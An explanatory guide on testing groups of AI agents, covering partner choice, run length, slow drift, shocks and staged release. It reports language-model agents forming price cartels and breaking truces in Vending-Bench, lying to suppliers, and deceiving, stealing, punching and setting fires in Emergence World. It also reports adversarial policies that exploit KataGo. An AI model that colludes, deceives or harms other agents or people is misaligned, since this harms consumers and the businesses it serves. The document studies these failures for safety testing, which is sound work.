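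The Arena has produced many cartels. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

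The prompt puts the models under pressure. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the prompt from an earlier Arena test, in which the models were told that they were competing with the other machines' operators and that the less profitable ones would be shut down. The quoted passage contains no request for a cartel, but testers who want to know how the same models behave in an ordinary business should also run the test without the threat.

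Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. The newer Opus 5.5 took part in no cartels in its four games. It considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. If both models were equally prone to cartels, the chance of such a complete split would be 1 in 210.

However, the partners changed along with the model. Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a price floor, while Opus 5.5 competed against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded. The thirty rejections suggest that Opus 5.5 itself is more cautious. Andon Labs could measure how much of the improvement comes from the model by also running Opus 5 with the newer partners and Opus 5.5 with the older ones.

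Partners mattered in an earlier set of five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed cartels. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. If Opus 4.8 had played only against GPT-5.5 and neither had proposed a cartel, a tester could not have learned that Opus 4.8 accepts such proposals.

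Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in separate internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. An exact test shows how easily chance could produce this gap. If the models were equally prone to cartels, the 13 runs with cartels would be a random selection from all 24. The probability that exactly k of the 13 belong to Fable 5 is

P(k) = C(12, k) × C(12, 13 − k) / C(24, 13)

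where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 9, this is 220 × 495 / 2,496,144, or 4.36%. Adding 0.58% for k = 10, 0.03% for k = 11 and almost nothing for k = 12 gives 4.98%. A gap of the same size in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10.

Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The same proportions in 24 runs per model would have given a p-value of about 0.008. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more opportunities to propose a deal. But Andon Labs found that the proportion of emails that were about coordination was more than twice as high for Fable 5.

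The one-agent version is still useful for testing behaviour that needs no rival, such as lying to suppliers, which Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all did. Solo scores are a less reliable guide to results in competition. Grok 4.7 earned more than Opus 5.5 when each ran alone ($10,537 compared with $9,235) but slightly less in the Arena ($7,930 compared with $8,094), although the Arena gap is small and could easily be chance over four games.

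In the Arena, models from different companies formed cartels by agreeing on prices over email, so using different models does not always prevent collusion. This qualifies Keppo and colleagues' suggestion that regulators could make collusion harder by encouraging firms to use different algorithms. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but a tester should at least try mixed groups both with and without a way to communicate.

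### Opponents trained to win

For the Q-learning sellers, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the most profitable way to exploit each frozen partner. Most agents are too complex for that, but a tester can instead train an opponent against them. This can reveal a lot, as it did with the Go program KataGo, which is stronger than any human player. KataGo learned by self-play, so it practised against opponents that play much as it does.

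Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an attacking program by playing it against the frozen copy. The attacker won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo had enough time per move to play at a superhuman level. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own and then surrounding the ring, not by playing Go well in the usual sense. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A strong human player learned to use the same method without a computer's help.

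Ordinary opponents have little reason to play this way, so more games against them would mostly have confirmed that KataGo is very strong. Random starting positions would not have helped either, because setting up the trap takes a long series of moves.

The weakness was also hard to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had introduced, was to add hand-built examples of the trap to the program's training. The second was repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and the third was a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program still won between 78% and 91% of their games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

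After repairing an agent, a developer should train a new opponent against it, because a win against the old opponent may show only that the agent has learned to recognise one attack. The test report should also state how much training the new opponent received, since an opponent that fails after a million training games might succeed after more.

For language-model agents, changing the partner's instructions may be easier than training its weights. The tester could have the partner propose a price floor, read how the agent refuses, and rewrite the proposal for the next run. Like the searches in the previous section, this one looks for cases that succeed, so the share of successful proposals does not estimate how often the agent would join a cartel in normal use.

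### Unfamiliar populations

A trained opponent shows what can happen in the worst case. To learn how an agent interacts with ordinary partners, a tester needs a varied group of them that the agent has never encountered. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a large collection of such partners in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*.

The developer first trains agents in one of Melting Pot's games, using any method. The test then freezes those agents and mixes them with a background population, a set of unfamiliar agents that the benchmark's designers trained separately. Each test scenario combines a game with a particular background population. The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 scenarios, and a 2022 update had more than 250. The score is the average reward of the developer's agents only.

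Melting Pot tests agents in two modes. In resident mode, they are the majority and a few outsiders join them. In visitor mode, they join a majority of outsiders. The two modes can give opposite results. Suppose ten agents share a fishery. Nine agents that fish moderately do well as residents with one greedy visitor, because the fish survive, but a moderate agent that visits nine greedy ones catches little before the fish are gone. A greedy agent does well as a visitor among moderate residents, but nine greedy residents empty the fishery.

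The greedy visitor would get a high score even though it takes fish from everyone else, because only its own reward counts towards the score. A safety tester should therefore record the background agents' rewards as well. The background population is also limited to the types of behaviour its designers thought of or happened to train.

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, applied the same idea to language models. Entrants designed agents for simulated social situations, such as haggling over a price or organising workers to demand better pay. The organisers then tested how well the agents found ways for everyone to gain when the partners and situations were new to them. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents fell well short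 of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The models behind them are now old, so the contest is better evidence for the method than for what current models can do.

### Choosing partners and proportions

A tester can build a set of partners from six groups:

| Partner | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Agents from the same training run | Habits of a settled group, such as stable collusion |
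| Agents from other training runs | Habits that work only with the original partner |
| Older and newer versions | Problems while users update at different times |
| Agents from other developers | Mismatched assumptions, or agreements between companies |
| Scripted partners | Reactions to a known behaviour, such as a price cut or an invitation to collude |
| Opponents trained against the agent | Weaknesses that ordinary partners rarely expose |

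Copies of a language model share the same weights, so there may be no second training run to supply an unfamiliar partner. The closest substitute is a copy with a different prompt and a memory of working with another partner. If two agents have developed a habit over many episodes, the tester can also replace one agent's memory with that of a copy from another pair and check whether the habit persists.

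Scripted partners take little compute to run, and their behaviour is easy to reproduce exactly. For a pricing agent, a small set could include one seller that never changes its price, one that always undercuts, one that retaliates after a price cut and one that proposes a cartel. A partner that stops replying halfway through is also worth including, because real agents crash.

Within each group, it is better to test with many partners once each than with one partner many times, for the same reason that it is better to spread runs over configurations. How to divide runs between the groups depends on what the tester wants to learn. To estimate how often the agent will fail in use, the tester should match the mix of partners that users are likely to have. To find out which partners cause trouble, the tester should give every pairing the same number of runs, since rare partners would otherwise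 get too few. A tester can do both by dividing the runs into two sets. Runs against trained opponents belong in neither set, because those opponents were trained to make the agent fail.

Groups of more than two agents also need testing in different mixtures. With ten agents, a tester could run separate tests with one, five and nine copies of the agent under test and fill the remaining places with outsiders. This covers both of Melting Pot's modes and a point between them. If the behaviour depends on a critical mass, the result may change abruptly between two of these tests, and the tester can then try the numbers in between.

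The number of combinations grows quickly. Six types of agent make 21 pairs and 56 groups of three, counting those that repeat a type. If the agents have different roles, such as buyer and seller, the 21 pairs become 36. For larger groups, testers can use a covering array, which is a set of groups that includes every pair of types without including every possible group.

### Reporting a table of pairings

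A single average hides which agents fail together. Suppose a tester runs three pricing models in every pairing. Model A proposes cartels and accepts them, model B accepts but never proposes, and model C does neither. The table shows the share of runs in which a cartel formed:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average over the six pairings is 25%, but no single pairing has a rate close to that. Model B's developer would find no cartels when testing B with copies of itself or with model C, but B joins one in most of its runs with model A.

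The table also allows a user to calculate the rate for a particular market. If 10% of sellers use A, 60% use B and 30% use C, and sellers meet at random, then 1% of pairs are A with A and 12% are A with B. The expected share of pairs with a cartel is

0.01 × 80% + 0.12 × 70% = 9.2%

If A's share grows to 40% while B's falls to 40% and C's to 20%, the figure rises to 35.2%, although no model has changed. Someone who has only the original average can't calculate the new figure.

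Each cell should also include the number of runs and the number of different partners, because zero observed failures can be weak evidence of a low failure rate. If a tester spreads 300 runs evenly over six pairings and sees no failures, each pairing has only 50 runs. The 3/N rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6% for each pairing, compared with 1% for the mixture as a whole.

For behaviour that one agent can start, a second table should show which agent started it and how the others responded. In the example, A and B appear in the same 70% cell, but A's developer has to stop the model from making proposals, while B's has to teach the model to refuse them. The second table needs to count how often each model could have made or refused a proposal, as well as how often it did, because a model that never received a proposal has not shown that it would refuse one.

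## Running the system long enough

A tester who has tried every likely partner can still miss a failure by ending each run too soon. Agents that cooperate for an hour may stop cooperating after a week, even without further training.

### How finished agents change

A finished agent's action depends on what it observes and what it remembers. Write oₜ for the observation on day t and mₜ for the memory. Then

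actionₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = g(mₜ, oₜ, actionₜ)

where g is the rule for updating the memory. Neither π nor g ever changes, but m does, so the same agent can react differently to the same observation on day 1 and day 50. For example, an agent with a record of three thefts by a neighbour may refuse to trade with it. If the memory holds only the last three days, the agent will forget the thefts and start trading again.

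Agents also read what other agents write, so habits can spread. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes AI Village, a long-running project in which agents have memory files, their own virtual computers and a group chat. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, started keeping a registry of other agents' milestones. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, it spent days recording Claude Opus 4.5's count of "fragments", from 845,000 upwards. A test of a few hours would be unlikely to reveal a habit like this.

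Starting resources can hide a problem until they run out. *Human Values Matter* simulates communities of GPT-4o agents that earn resources by working in shared factories. Each agent starts with 7 to 9 units and uses about one a day, so nobody can starve in the first six days. A five-day test would find no starvation even if no agent worked.

Finally, agents can't undo some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Suppose a group has a 1% chance each day of doing something irreversible. The chance that it has done so by day T is 1 − 0.99ᵀ, which is 14% after 15 days, 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year.

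### A drift that stays hidden

Suppose ten agents share a reservoir that holds 1,000 litres and gains 120 litres a day. It starts full, and on day 0 each agent uses 10 litres. Every day, each agent looks up the average use on the previous day and takes 1% more, to be safe. On day t, the group therefore uses

100 × 1.01ᵗ litres

The agents' water use stays below the inflow of 120 litres through day 18, so the reservoir remains full. From day 19, they use more than flows in. The reservoir is still 91% full on day 30, but it runs dry on day 57.

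The reservoir would be full every day of a 15-day test. A tester who also recorded the agents' water use would see it rise 16% by day 15 and could calculate when it would exceed the inflow.

### Five worlds for 15 days

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents together for 15 days, much longer than most tests do. They built five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules, tools and starting conditions. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini.

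The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, many of which work only in particular places. Each agent has a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. Its energy falls constantly, and it dies if the energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three and earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. A proposal supported by 70% of the agents can change the constitution, add a tool, create an agent or permanently remove one.

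The prompt calls violence criminal and theft illegal, and the tool descriptions for punching, stealing and arson repeat such warnings. But the prompt also lists punching as a way to restore "influence", one of the needs the agent has to maintain. The conflict mediator's role includes "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's instructions include "take what you can". The agents therefore didn't invent violence unprompted. But every world had the same prompts, so the differences between the single-model worlds still suggest that the models matter.

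Akkil and colleagues measured each world with eleven indicators. The table shows eight of them, using the crime totals from the company's own announcement, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*:

| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Punches, thefts and arson | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
| Places visited by at least three agents | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% | 100% |
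| Tools used by at least three agents | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| New tools | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The other three indicators cover voting, relationships and the economy. Akkil and colleagues consider a world healthy if 55% to 85% of votes are in favour. The Claude agents cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour, which suggests that they hardly questioned each other's proposals. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted. The Gemini agents declared the most relationships, and the mixed world had the most trade and the most unequal distribution of credits.

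No single indicator is enough to judge a world. The GPT-5-mini world looks almost as safe as the Claude world if crime is the only measure, but its agents neglected to keep themselves alive and all died within seven days. The Grok agents began punching each other within hours, and their world ended after about four days. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived.

### Checking deception against the records

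The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for deception in all 70,489 recorded actions, and it flagged 81. They compared each flagged statement with the town's records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed 39 deceptions, mostly by agents that begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none. Another 14 flags were wrong, including several on true complaints about theft and arson, and the researchers couldn't check 17. The remaining 11 came from experiments in which Claude agents spread false claims to see how others reacted.

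This check removes false alarms, but it can't find deceptions the judge never flagged. It also can't always show that an agent knew its statement was false. In the mixed world, the agents voted to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Akkil and colleagues later count a claim about Lux as misinformation, though it may have been an honest mistake based on the town's own record.

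The Claude world has the most confirmed deceptions partly because it ran longer. It had 18 cases in 15 days, or 1.2 per day, compared with about one per day in the Grok world. Some of the cases are also repeats, because the same lie sent by one agent to five others counted as five cases.

### Behaviour in the mixed world

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the society around it. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived with other Grok agents, compared with 0.4% in the mixed world. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%, or three violations in 8,168 actions.

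The Grok comparison changes both the agents' neighbours and their roles, so it can't separate the two effects. In the Grok world, the agents Blackbox, Anchor and Flora were all involved in early fights. In the mixed world, Grok controlled only Blackbox, while Gemini controlled Anchor and Flora. Roles or individual histories may matter a lot, because the three Gemini agents in the mixed world had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%.

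All three Claude violations came from Kade, an agent with the same role in both worlds. It committed none in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 in the mixed world. Even if its violation rate per action were the same in both, there would be about a one-in-three chance of all three falling in the mixed world. The log provides better evidence of a cause. On day 10, after Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora, stole from it twice and mentioned the fires. The Claude world had no arson to retaliate against.

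Emergence AI goes further and states that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" in mixed groups. One episode by one of two agents is weak support for such a general claim. The announcement also reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, while the paper reports 237.

Crimes in the mixed world eventually levelled off. According to the announcement, seven of the ten agents had died, which would explain this more simply than Akkil and colleagues' suggestion that the agents may have developed restraint. One of the seven was Mira, which had committed 102 of the 237 violations in the paper's count and cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

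### How far to trust the result

The researchers ran each world several times and report that its general character stayed the same, but they show only one run of each and don't report how often the outcomes matched. If "several" meant three matching runs, each new run could still have up to a 63% chance (1 − 0.05^(1/3)) of ending differently, by the same 95% standard as the 3/N rule. The results therefore aren't enough to rank the models reliably.

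The researchers also used cheaper models because long runs take so many model calls, and stronger models have since replaced them. The town offered agents a tool for arson, so it is a poor guide to how often agents would damage anything in an office. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which sells AI products and argues in its announcement that autonomous systems need formally verified safety controls. That interest is a reason to want outside replication, which another group could attempt using the released prompts, settings and logs.

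Emergence AI has since run a second season, which Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026) described as under way in July. 杨's *AI模拟实验现失控行为* reports that it had seven worlds, lasted 16 days and added shocks such as phishing and false information. In one scenario, agents voted to "kill" another agent after accepting a false claim from other agents without checking it. Agents also developed a language that human observers found hard to understand. These results add examples of surprising behaviour, but they are not an independent replication because they come from the same company.

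AI Village is independent and has run for much longer. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes day 433, with newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But the organisers periodically give the agents new goals, so it is hard to tell whether a change comes from running time or a new goal. This makes AI Village better for discovering late behaviours than for measuring their causes.

### Whether early signs can replace long runs

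Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds had visibly diverged within the first week and suggest that early data could predict the final outcome. After three days, their judge had flagged 0 actions in the Claude world, 12 in the GPT-5-mini world, 30 in the mixed world, 90 in the Gemini world and 244 in the Grok world. Ten agents survived in each of the Claude and Gemini worlds, three in the mixed world, and none in the GPT-5-mini and Grok worlds. The number of early flags therefore differed clearly between worlds but did not predict survival.

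Two of the worlds had also ended by day 7, which left only three outcomes to predict. To test a forecast properly, the researchers would have to choose the early measure and the prediction rule before applying them to new runs. A seven-day test would also have missed every deception the judge later found in the Claude world, because it flagged nothing there until day 10.

A more specific early sign, from research on tipping points, is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small shocks as it approaches a tipping point. The reservoir shows a similar effect. If a leak removes 100 litres on day 0, the reservoir refills in 6 days. After the same leak on day 5, it takes 10 days. After a leak on day 10, it never refills, because the agents' growing use soon takes all the inflow. A tester who added these leaks would discover the problem more than a week before the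 undisturbed reservoir's level began to fall.

Researchers can also look for slow recovery without causing a shock. Let xₜ be the difference between a community's population on day t and its average population. A simple model is

xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + random noise

The number a is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each day's deviation follows the previous day's. A deviation halves in one day if a is 0.5, and in between six and seven days if a is 0.9. The half-life in days is ln 0.5 / ln a, which grows without limit as a approaches 1.

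*Human Values Matter* applies this idea to its factory communities. Agents there can share resources, attack each other or pay to create new residents. The researchers gave each agent a 50% chance of receiving a prompt that rejected a particular value, such as benevolence. From the changes in population, they estimated a stable size and a smaller, unstable one. A community that falls below the unstable size tends to keep shrinking. The last column of the table applies the half-life formula to their autocorrelations:

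| Value that about half the agents reject | Gap between stable and unstable sizes | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 agents | 0.958 | 16 days |
| None | 19.0 agents | 0.985 | 46 days |
| Power | 11.2 agents | 0.989 | 63 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 agents | 0.993 | 99 days |

The two measures rank the communities in the same order. Communities with the smallest gap, which a small loss could push into decline, also appear to recover most slowly. Losing six agents would be enough to push a community at its estimated stable size into decline if half its agents reject benevolence, but not if it has no value prompts.

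However, the half-lives are too long to take literally, because the simulations lasted only 50 or 100 days. The communities also started with 3 to 33 agents, and one that grows steadily towards its normal size has a high autocorrelation even if it would recover quickly from a shock. The simple model also fits poorly. With a = 0.958, it predicts an autocorrelation of 0.65 to 0.71 at lags of eight to ten days, but the measured value had become negative by then.

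The researchers calculated the autocorrelations from finished runs that had not collapsed, without adding any shocks. Their results suggest that some kinds of community are more fragile than others. They don't show that autocorrelation rises before a particular community collapses, which a tester would need to know to use it as a warning.

Even a reliable measure of slowing down would warn only of a gradual approach to a tipping point, not of a sudden event such as a vote to remove an agent. Emergence AI itself argues that groups of agents can collapse too abruptly for people to step in, which fits poorly with the early prediction hoped for in the paper. For now, early signs can help a tester decide which runs deserve more time, but their absence is not a good reason to cut a test short.

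### Choosing the length

A test needs to last long enough for the slowest important process to take effect. The tester can list how long stored resources last, how far back the agents' memories go, and how often agents receive new funds or partners. A test of starvation in the factory communities has to last well beyond nine days, because some agents can live that long on their initial resources.

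The length of the planned use sets a second minimum for the length of the test. If a customer will run the agents for 90 days without a reset, a 15-day test leaves 75 days untested. The tester could run many groups for 15 days to measure common early failures and a few for at least 90 days to look for late ones.

More short runs can't replace long ones. Ten groups that each run for 15 days without a failure give 150 days of data. If the risk is the same every day, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 2% per day. But the reservoir would pass this test every time, because its risk is zero for weeks and then rises.

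It helps to count actions as well as days. Kade took more than twice as many actions in the mixed world as in the Claude world, although both ran for 15 days. In AI Village, Gemini 3.1 Pro once miscalculated a pause and did nothing for 24 hours. An idle day like that would lengthen a test but add little evidence about how the agent behaves.

### Speeding up a simulation

Long runs can take a lot of computation. In *Human Values Matter*, each agent used about 5,560 tokens, or pieces of text, per simulated day. At that rate, a simulated year with 16 agents would take about 32 million tokens.

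The safest way to save time is to skip periods when nothing happens. If every agent is asleep until 8:00, the simulator can jump straight to 8:00, as long as it still updates energy, prices and anything else that changes overnight. It can also run separate worlds in parallel. Emergence World follows New York time and uses live news, so a faster version would need to replay recorded news and weather.

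Testers can also save a world and continue it several times. Twenty separate 15-day runs take 300 days of simulation. Four ten-day runs, each continued five times for another five days, take 140 days and also give 20 endings. But those endings are not independent, because each group of five shares its first ten days. An unusual start in one of the four worlds would affect a quarter of the results.

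Other shortcuts change the system itself. A cheaper model may behave differently, an agent with a shorter memory can forget which agents harmed it, and taking turns can prevent agents from interfering with each other. Starting with less food makes a shortage come sooner, but agents may also share less when food is scarce. These shortcuts can help find failures, but the tester should confirm each failure at normal settings. To check a shortcut, the tester can run the fast and normal versions several times each and compare the agents' actions as well as the final results.

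### Choosing shocks

The most useful shocks are events that could happen in real use, such as a crashed agent, a failed tool, a budget cut, a lost memory or a false message. Akkil and colleagues distinguish shocks aimed at one agent, such as phishing, from those that affect all agents, such as a sudden shortage. A shock to one agent can show whether the others correct the problem or pass it on.

Each shock needs a comparison run without it. The tester can save the state of the simulated world on day 10, then continue some copies normally and add the shock to others. Repeating this from day 40 shows whether recovery has slowed. The shock should be small at first, because a large one could cause a collapse even in a healthy group. As with a search, the share of failures in these runs is not the normal failure rate.

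### When to stop

As with training, the tester should choose the length of the run before seeing any results. A rule such as "stop after seven quiet days" would have ended the reservoir test 50 days before the water ran out, and the Claude world before its first flagged deception.

The tester can end a run early if the result can no longer change, such as when every agent has died, or if continuing could cause real harm. The tester should record the day it ended and count any failure that occurred. A run that reaches its planned end without a failure counts as failure-free only up to that day. If an important measure is still drifting at that point, as water use would be after 15 days, the tester should extend the run.

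If a system will run for longer than the developer can test it, the developer can reset it at intervals no longer than the tested period. The reset has to clear everything that carries over from day to day. If it clears the agents' memories but leaves their shared files, the agents can read the old files and develop the same behaviours again.

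## Judging a test report and deciding on release

The person who decides whether a group of agents is ready for use often had no part in the testing, and has to work out from a report which conclusions the results support.

### An invented test of five purchasing agents

A hypothetical company wants five copies of a language-model agent to buy supplies for its five departments. The agents share a monthly budget and a file of notes. They negotiate with outside sellers, some of which also use AI agents. The company plans to run them for 26 weeks at a time without clearing their memories.

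A run counts as a failure if the agents together exceed the budget, if two of them buy the same item for the same need, or if an agent pays over 10% more than another approved seller is charging. The testers have enough computing time for 2,000 simulated weeks. The results below are invented too.

| Part of the test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broad coverage: random weeks modelled on the company's purchasing records, with its current sellers | 600 of 1 week | No failures |
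| Search for configurations that fail | 400 of 1 week | Duplicate orders in 12 runs |
| Partner changes: 20 unfamiliar seller agents, 20 runs with each | 400 of 1 week | Over budget in 18 runs, all with one seller |
| Long runs | 10 of 26 weeks | Overpayment in 2 runs, starting in weeks 19 and 23 |
| Held back for repeats and repairs | 340 weeks in total | Not yet used |

By the 3/N rule, the 600 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.5% on the weekly failure rate. But this bound applies only to the current sellers and to the first week after a fresh start, because every run began with empty memories. Even if the company restarted the agents every week, a rate of 0.5% would mean a 23% chance (1 − 0.995⁵²) of at least one failure in a year.

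The 12 duplicate orders all came from one fault. Two departments ran out of the same item while a seller was slow to confirm an order, so both agents ordered it. The manager reading the report can conclude that the fault exists, but not that the agents fail in 3% of weeks, because these runs came from a search.

The seller that caused the overspending offered each agent a discount that expired within the hour, and all five usually accepted. Reporting that "95.5% of partner tests were clean" would be accurate but would obscure the fact that this seller caused a failure in 90% of its runs. The evidence that the other 19 sellers are safe is weak, since 20 clean runs with a seller are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%. If the 20 sellers were a random sample, up to about 22% of all seller agents could cause similar failures.

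Five copies could realistically make the same mistake together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name.

With two failures in ten long runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Better evidence of a problem is that, in all ten runs, the agents asked for fewer and fewer second quotes as their notes filled up with remarks about trusted sellers. The manager can conclude that 26 weeks is too long, but not that 18 weeks is safe. Ten runs without a failure by week 18 are still consistent with a 26% chance of failing by then, and the testers would be choosing the limit after seeing the results.

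If the testers had spent all 2,000 weeks on broad coverage, they might have reported an upper bound of 0.15%, but they could not have found the problem with the unfamiliar seller or the slow change in the agents' habits.

### Repairing the agents and testing again

The manager rejects the original plan, and the company makes three changes. The purchasing software now reserves the money and the item before an agent can place an order. The company will clear the agents' memories and notes every four weeks. The agents may deal only with current sellers.

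The testers use 20 of the remaining weeks to repeat, without the repair, one configuration that led to duplicate orders, and it fails five times. With the repair, it passes all 15 times. If the failure rate were still 25%, 15 passes in a row would happen by chance 1.3% of the time. Five runs with the seller that offers short-lived discounts also pass.

But the 600 broad-coverage runs came from agents without the reservation system, so they are weaker evidence about the new version. The testers therefore spend the last 300 weeks on 75 four-week runs with the repaired agents and the current sellers. None fails, which gives an upper bound of 4% on the chance of failure in a four-week period. At that upper bound, the chance of at least one failure over the 13 periods in a year would still be 41%.

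That is the worst case consistent with the evidence, not a forecast. If a failure would be expensive, the manager should not approve unsupervised use on this evidence. The manager could instead approve a small trial in which people can still stop an order.

### Five kinds of validity

The purchasing test could have the right number of runs and still mislead the manager. In their 2025 guidance for organisations that control all their own agents, Reid and colleagues recommend checking a test's validity, meaning whether it measures what the tester intends and supports the conclusions that people base on it. They distinguish five kinds:

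| Kind of validity | Question | Possible weakness in the purchasing test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | The broad-coverage runs contained no short-lived discounts |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted standard or with real outcomes? | Nobody has compared simulated failures with real ones |
| Construct | Does the measure capture what the tester cares about? | The price rule can't detect that all sellers are charging too much |
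| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Real sellers may send files and messages that the simulated ones never do |
| Consequential | What happens if people act on a wrong result? | The company might sign a contract it can't cancel |

The weakness in the price rule could easily matter, because sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board even after the researchers had removed every direct way for them to communicate. If all the approved sellers did this, the purchasing agents could pay far too much without ever paying 10% more than another seller was charging. The company could also compare prices with last year's, adjusted for inflation.

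These questions help a reader find weaknesses, but they don't produce a score or a pass mark. Criterion validity is especially hard to establish before release, because the best standard is how often the agents fail in real use. The company could replay last year's purchases and compare the agents' choices with those of its human buyers, but the sellers in those records were responding to people, not agents.

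### What a safety factor can and can't do

Simulations leave things out, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate p by a safety factor n to estimate the rate in real use:

estimated rate = p × n

For example, a simulated rate of 2% and a factor of 3 give an estimate of 6%. The factor should be larger if the simulation represents a complex setting, and smaller if the setting is limited and the simulation is well validated.

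This doesn't help the manager, because the repaired agents had no failures, and zero multiplied by any factor is zero. The manager could instead multiply the upper bound of 4%. A factor of 3 would give 12% and a factor of 10 would give 40%, which could lead to different decisions, and the simulation doesn't show which factor is right.

A trial with real sellers could estimate the factor. If the agents fail in 2% of simulated weeks and 6% of real ones, the factor is 3. But by then the company has measured the real rate and no longer needs the factor, except perhaps to predict how often the next version will fail.

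Even that prediction assumes that the simulation understates every kind of failure equally. If simulated sellers always confirmed orders at once, the test would produce none of the duplicate orders caused by slow confirmations, and multiplying zero by any factor would still give zero. The simulation might also exaggerate other failures. A safety factor can express how cautious a manager wants to be, but its size is a judgement rather than a test result.

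To find rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions over many repeats under normal conditions, and they don't rely on the factor.

### Four stages of release

Tests before release can't settle the question, so the staged testing that Reid and colleagues recommend continues into real use:

1. **Simulations and probing.** Simplified scenarios give early clues about how the agents interact.
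2. **Sandboxed testing.** The agents work under realistic constraints but can't affect anything outside the test.
3. **Pilot programme.** The agents do real work on a small scale, with extra safety controls and closer human supervision.
4. **Full deployment with monitoring.** The organisation watches for known failures and keeps ways to discover unknown ones, such as user feedback.

Each stage should confirm what the testers learned in the previous stage. If the results disagree, the organisation should find out why before continuing.

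In the purchasing example, the pilot could last 12 weeks, with a person approving every order. Twelve weeks without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22% per week, so the pilot would provide little evidence about rare failures. Its main use is to find differences from the simulation, such as a seller that takes three days to reply.

Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision can also hide coordination problems that appear once it is relaxed. If the approver cancels every duplicate order, the purchasing records will contain no duplicates. The company should therefore count the orders that agents tried to place, not just those that went through. It can then reduce supervision in steps, for example by requiring approval only for orders above $500.

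### Testing with agents from other organisations

The 2025 guidance assumes that one organisation controls every agent, but the purchasing company doesn't control its sellers' agents. A follow-up report by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers this situation. It recommends testing the whole system as the organisation will use it, starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions. Testers should introduce faults where work passes between agents, such as a delayed reply or contradictory results from two tools, and check whether the agents stop the error from spreading or make it worse.

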